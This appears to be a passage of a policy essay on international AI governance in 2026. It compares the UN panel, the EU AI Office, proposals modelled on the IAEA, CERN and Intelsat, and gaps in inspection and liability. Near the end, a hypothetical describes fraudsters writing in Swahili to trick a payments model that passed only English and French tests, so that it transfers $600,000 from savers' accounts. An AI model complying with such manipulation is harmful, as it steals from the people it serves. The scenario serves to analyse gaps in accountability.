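Two days after Burnham's announcement, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain would seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. A common standard could spare companies from conflicting rules, but Britain is meanwhile asking others to accept independent checks that its own law does not yet require. On 4 December, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, listed other obstacles, including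 American reservations, Chinese ambitions, lobbying by the big technology companies and a very tight timetable.

### What already exists

Some of what the September signatories asked for already exists. At the Seoul summit in 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to start a network of government safety institutes, according to Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The network first met that November, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By the time of the Paris Declaration, it had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

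| Body | What it does | Can it compel anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Network of government institutes | Compares methods of testing models | No |
| UN scientific panel | Reports on what AI can do and its risks | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Brings all UN members together to talk | No |
| The European Commission's AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models in the EU | Yes, any company that offers such a model in the EU |
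| National authorities in the EU | Supervise most products and services that use AI | Yes, within their own country |

Joining the network gives a member no legal powers abroad. Some members, such as the AI Office, have legal powers at home, but Britain's institute has none and tests models with the companies' permission.

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in 2025. Its 40 experts serve as individuals and may not use their reports to tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) welcomed it as the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has authority over companies.

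The EU is the only case here of several states sharing real power over AI companies. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone enforces the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

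National authorities enforce most of the rules on finished products, such as software that ranks job applicants. Suppose a Spanish company builds such a product on an American model, and the product unfairly rejects older applicants. The fault could lie in the model or in what the Spanish company did with it, so national and EU supervisors might each wait for the other to act. The Act partly addresses this. If the Spanish authority cannot finish its investigation without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office also supervises a product directly if the same company made both the product and the model.

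### Seven kinds of institution

*International AI Institutions*, a review by Maas and Villalobos, sorts the proposals into seven models. Most of the models have a counterpart in another field, and several of the 2026 plans fit one of them fairly well.

| Model | Example outside AI | Closest AI plan or body in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | UN scientific panel |
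| Building political consensus and setting norms | UN climate conferences | Global Dialogue; Manchester Compact |
| Coordinating policy and regulation | ICAO, for civil aviation | Network of government institutes |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | IAEA | The institution in the September call, if it could verify compliance |
| Stabilising and responding to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | Carney's proposal |
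| Joint research | CERN | No firm plan |
| Distributing benefits and access | Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines | The "trusted partners" scheme; Altman's forum |

One organisation can do several of these jobs, but they can conflict. A body that distributes access to models and punishes rule-breakers has a useful penalty, which is to withdraw access. But its staff may be slow to report a violation if reporting it would cut off hospitals in a poor country.

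In a 2025 paper, Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, proposed combining four institutions. Each country would regulate its own frontier developers, with computing power determining which models are covered. An International AI Agency would check whether the national regulators were doing their jobs. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified regulator could not import advanced AI chips. The United States and its allies would also train frontier models together, in partnership with companies.

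The system would work because a country that refused inspection would lose access to chips it needs. The IAEA, by contrast, depends on the Security Council for binding sanctions, which any permanent member can veto. The threat of losing chips works on countries that import them, but much less well on the United States, whose companies design most of them, and it will weaken against China as Chinese factories improve.

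In a related 2023 proposal, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested that an international organisation certify countries rather than companies, as aviation bodies audit how well a state supervises its airlines. Members would then refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made using AI. Company secrets would stay with national regulators, which makes the proposal easier to accept. However, the international body would learn of a bad model only if the national regulator looked for it.

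### Two meanings of "CERN for AI"

People use "CERN for AI" to describe plans that have little in common. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues described an international safety project that would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models to study how to make those models safe. They noted that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models, and that companies might not want to share their models with it.

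Other writers want a joint laboratory to build the most advanced models itself. Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the strictest version in 2023, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only place in the world allowed to build such models.

The choice between these two kinds of laboratory matters more for accountability than the comparison with CERN suggests. Companies and national institutes could still do the research if a joint safety laboratory failed, but nobody else would have the models or staff to notice if the world's only frontier laboratory failed. A sole frontier laboratory would need a strong outside inspector, and its members would be poor inspectors if they all depended on its results. Either kind of laboratory would probably work better if its members contributed cash rather than parts, given the trouble ITER has had with parts supplied by its members.

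### Intelsat: votes in proportion to investment

In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, as a model for governing very advanced AI. Intelsat offers a way to share control of an expensive technology that one country leads. The United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat in 1964, and each had votes in proportion to what it invested. The American share began at 61%.

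The United States held 61% of the votes, so a simple majority would have let it decide everything alone. For important decisions, the founders therefore required the supporters' votes to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points. This meant the United States needed partners holding at least 12.5%, for a total of 73.5%. The other members held 39% between them and could not pass anything without the United States.

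Permanent agreements replaced this arrangement in 1973. Each member invested in proportion to its use of the satellites, and no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. A member with 40% could therefore block the two-thirds route, but not a decision that nearly everyone else supported.

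Intelsat tied votes to use of the system, which is a good answer to a country that will not join a body in which it has one vote out of 190. The United States got early control, and its partners got satellites sooner than they could have built them. The American share of the votes fell as others used the system more. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival organisation, but Intelsat still spread to most of the world before its members turned it into a private company in 2001.

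Intelsat is a weaker model for oversight. Its members mostly wanted the same thing, a working telephone or television link. An AI body might have to tell its largest investor that a profitable model is unsafe, and if votes were weighted by investment, that investor would have the most say in the decision. The body could instead let investors vote on budgets and give safety decisions to a board on which each state has one vote. Intelsat had an assembly in which each state had one vote, but its board ran the satellites.

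### Objections and replies

An international body without the United States and China would miss most frontier developers. Støre said Trump's position is that only beating China matters. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) also describes the two powers moving further apart. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* reports that both signed a statement with dozens of other countries at the New Delhi summit, but the statement contained no binding commitments.

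The usual reply is to start with the countries and companies that are willing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without China and France, which did not join until 1992. Two leading American companies signed the Paris Declaration although their government did not. This is a reasonable way to begin shared testing, but it is much less useful for stopping a dangerous release, because a company that disagrees can leave and a government outside the agreement has no duty to help.

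Another worry is that a regulator would slow AI development. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, ridiculed the idea as "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that models would wait in long queues for approval while China accepted no such limits. The wait could be short if only a few of the most powerful models needed approval, as all three company heads proposed. The objection about China is harder to answer if the regulator is purely American, but it is also a reason to include China, as OpenAI suggested. Including China would help only if each side could check the other.

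Checking is difficult because, as SiliconANGLE noted, inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant but see little of what happens inside a data centre. Supporters of controls on computing reply that large data centres are hard to hide and that inspectors can count the chips. A chip count helps show how much training a country could do, but not which models it has trained. Nuclear inspectors can also look for missing plutonium, whereas someone can steal a model by copying it, which leaves nothing missing for inspectors to find.

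Another question is which country to trust to lead the body. The United States would be judging its own companies, on which its economy and armed forces increasingly depend. Britain has less at stake, but it isn't disinterested either, since Google DeepMind is based in London. Amodei has called for democratic countries to lead and coordinate, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Chinese officials are unlikely to see such a group as neutral.

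The number of initiatives is itself becoming a problem, a version of what Bovens called the problem of many eyes. A company whose model escapes a test might report it to its own government, the network of institutes, the Paris signatories and a future UN body, all with different definitions of an incident. Some governments have noticed this problem. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which creates no legal obligations, British and Norwegian ministers agreed on 12 November to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other.

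### The five questions

The UN institution in the September call and OpenAI's American-led forum are the most developed proposals for a new international body backed by governments or a leading company, though neither is very developed. The second column of answers combines Lehane's remarks in May with Altman's article in July.

| | Institution in the September call | OpenAI's forum |
|---|---|---|
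| Who belongs, and with what vote? | UN member states would explore creating it; no answer on votes | Governments, independent experts and others, with the US leading and China possibly a member; no answer on votes |
| Who runs it? | No answer | The US would lead; national safety institutes might do the work |
| Who can inspect? | It would "enable verification"; no answer on who could enter a company or see its models | Experts would analyse capabilities and risks; no answer on their right of access |
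| Who can stop or correct a model? | It could convene states after a model crosses a threshold; no answer on what they could then do | It could deny technology to those who break the rules; no answer on stopping a release |
| Who answers to the injured? | No answer | No answer |

The appeal omits details on the matters that have caused other joint bodies the most trouble. For example, "enable verification" could mean a team of inspectors with the right to enter, or a website where national institutes post their results. Some omissions are reasonable, since a two-page appeal cannot contain a treaty and diplomats often leave voting rules until they know who is taking part.

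### A model that passes in Canada and causes harm in Kenya

Suppose a body like this exists, and its members have agreed to accept each other's tests. A Canadian company builds a model, and Canada's safety institute uses English and French prompts to try to trick it into making fraudulent payments. The model refuses every time and passes. A savings cooperative in Nairobi then uses it to answer members' messages and move their money. Fraudsters write to it in Swahili, and it sends them $200 from each of 3,000 accounts, $600,000 in all.

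The company could have tested the model in Swahili, and the cooperative could have limited what the model could transfer. Kenyan regulators and courts can hold the cooperative to account. Its members might also sue the Canadian company in Kenya, although they may need a Canadian court to enforce the judgment if the company has no money in Kenya. Accountability for the theft is therefore not diluted, even though it makes little sense for any one member to sue an overseas company for $200.

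The narrower failure is that nobody tested the model in a language most Kenyans speak before it was approved for use in Kenya. Canada's institute could have prevented this, and Canada's parliament can ask why it didn't, so the institute is on both lists. But Canadian politicians have little reason to investigate a lack of testing in Swahili. Kenya's regulator knew the local languages and might have spotted the gap, but it couldn't have acted on it if Kenya's government had promised to accept Canadian results without further checks.

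The case would be worse if the joint body itself had chosen the tests and issued the certificate. If its members had agreed on the list of languages unanimously, each government could question its own delegate, who would say that no delegate could have changed the list alone. If the body also had legal immunity like ITER's, the Kenyan savers could not sue it. That comes close to dilution, and it would result from how the members had arranged their joint decision.

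The EU's rules for AI products avoid part of this problem. If a product is dangerous in Spain, the Spanish authority can restrict it there even if it passed its checks in Ireland. Spain must tell the Commission and the other members, who normally have three months to object. If nobody objects, the other countries must also take appropriate action. Otherwise, the Commission decides. A similar rule would let Kenya suspend the model the same week and resolve any dispute with Canada afterwards. Neither the September signatories nor OpenAI proposed such a rule.

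Stopping the model would not return anyone's money. Space law has a precedent for compensation. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage it does on the ground in another country, even if no one was careless. States that launch together are jointly and severally liable. The injured country makes the claim, so its citizens do not have to sue abroad. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million, about half what Canada had asked for.

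Under that arrangement, Kenya would claim the $600,000 from Canada, which could try to recover it from the company. If states were liable for models they had tested, governments would have a reason not to test. Making the developer's home country liable would avoid this, but the United States would then carry most of the risk and have one more reason to stay out. The Paris signatories only recognised a need for clearer law on "large-scale damages", and $600,000 might not qualify.
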